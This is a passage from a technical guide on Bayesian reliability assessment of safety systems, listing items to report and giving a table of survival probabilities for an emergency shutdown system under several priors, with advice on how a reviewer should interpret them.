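- the tipping point, in terms that the reviewer can compare with records
- results under at least one different likelihood
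- the effective number of draws behind any reweighted result
- every change to the prior after the first results, with the reason
- for a neural network, the inference method and temperature, and the action that each retrained version would take on shifted inputs

The central table could be this short for the operator whose system has handled 1,000 demands without a failure and who requires a 90% chance that it will survive the next 1,000.

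| Prior | Chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands |
|---|---|
| Planned: 10,000 earlier demands with one failure | 0.92 |
| Only 5,000 of those demands relevant, including the failure | 0.86 |
| Uniform | 0.50 |
| Uniform in log p, from 10⁻⁹ | 0.95 |
| Tipping point: about 8,000 relevant demands with one failure | 0.90 |

The reviewer should not be much worried by the uniform row, whose prior has a mean failure probability of one half for an emergency shutdown system, or reassured by the logarithmic row, whose result depends on an arbitrary lower limit. The useful comparison is between the planned prior and the tipping point. The system does not meet the requirement if more than about 2,000 of the successful demands in the earlier record no longer count because the operating conditions or the equipment changed partway through.
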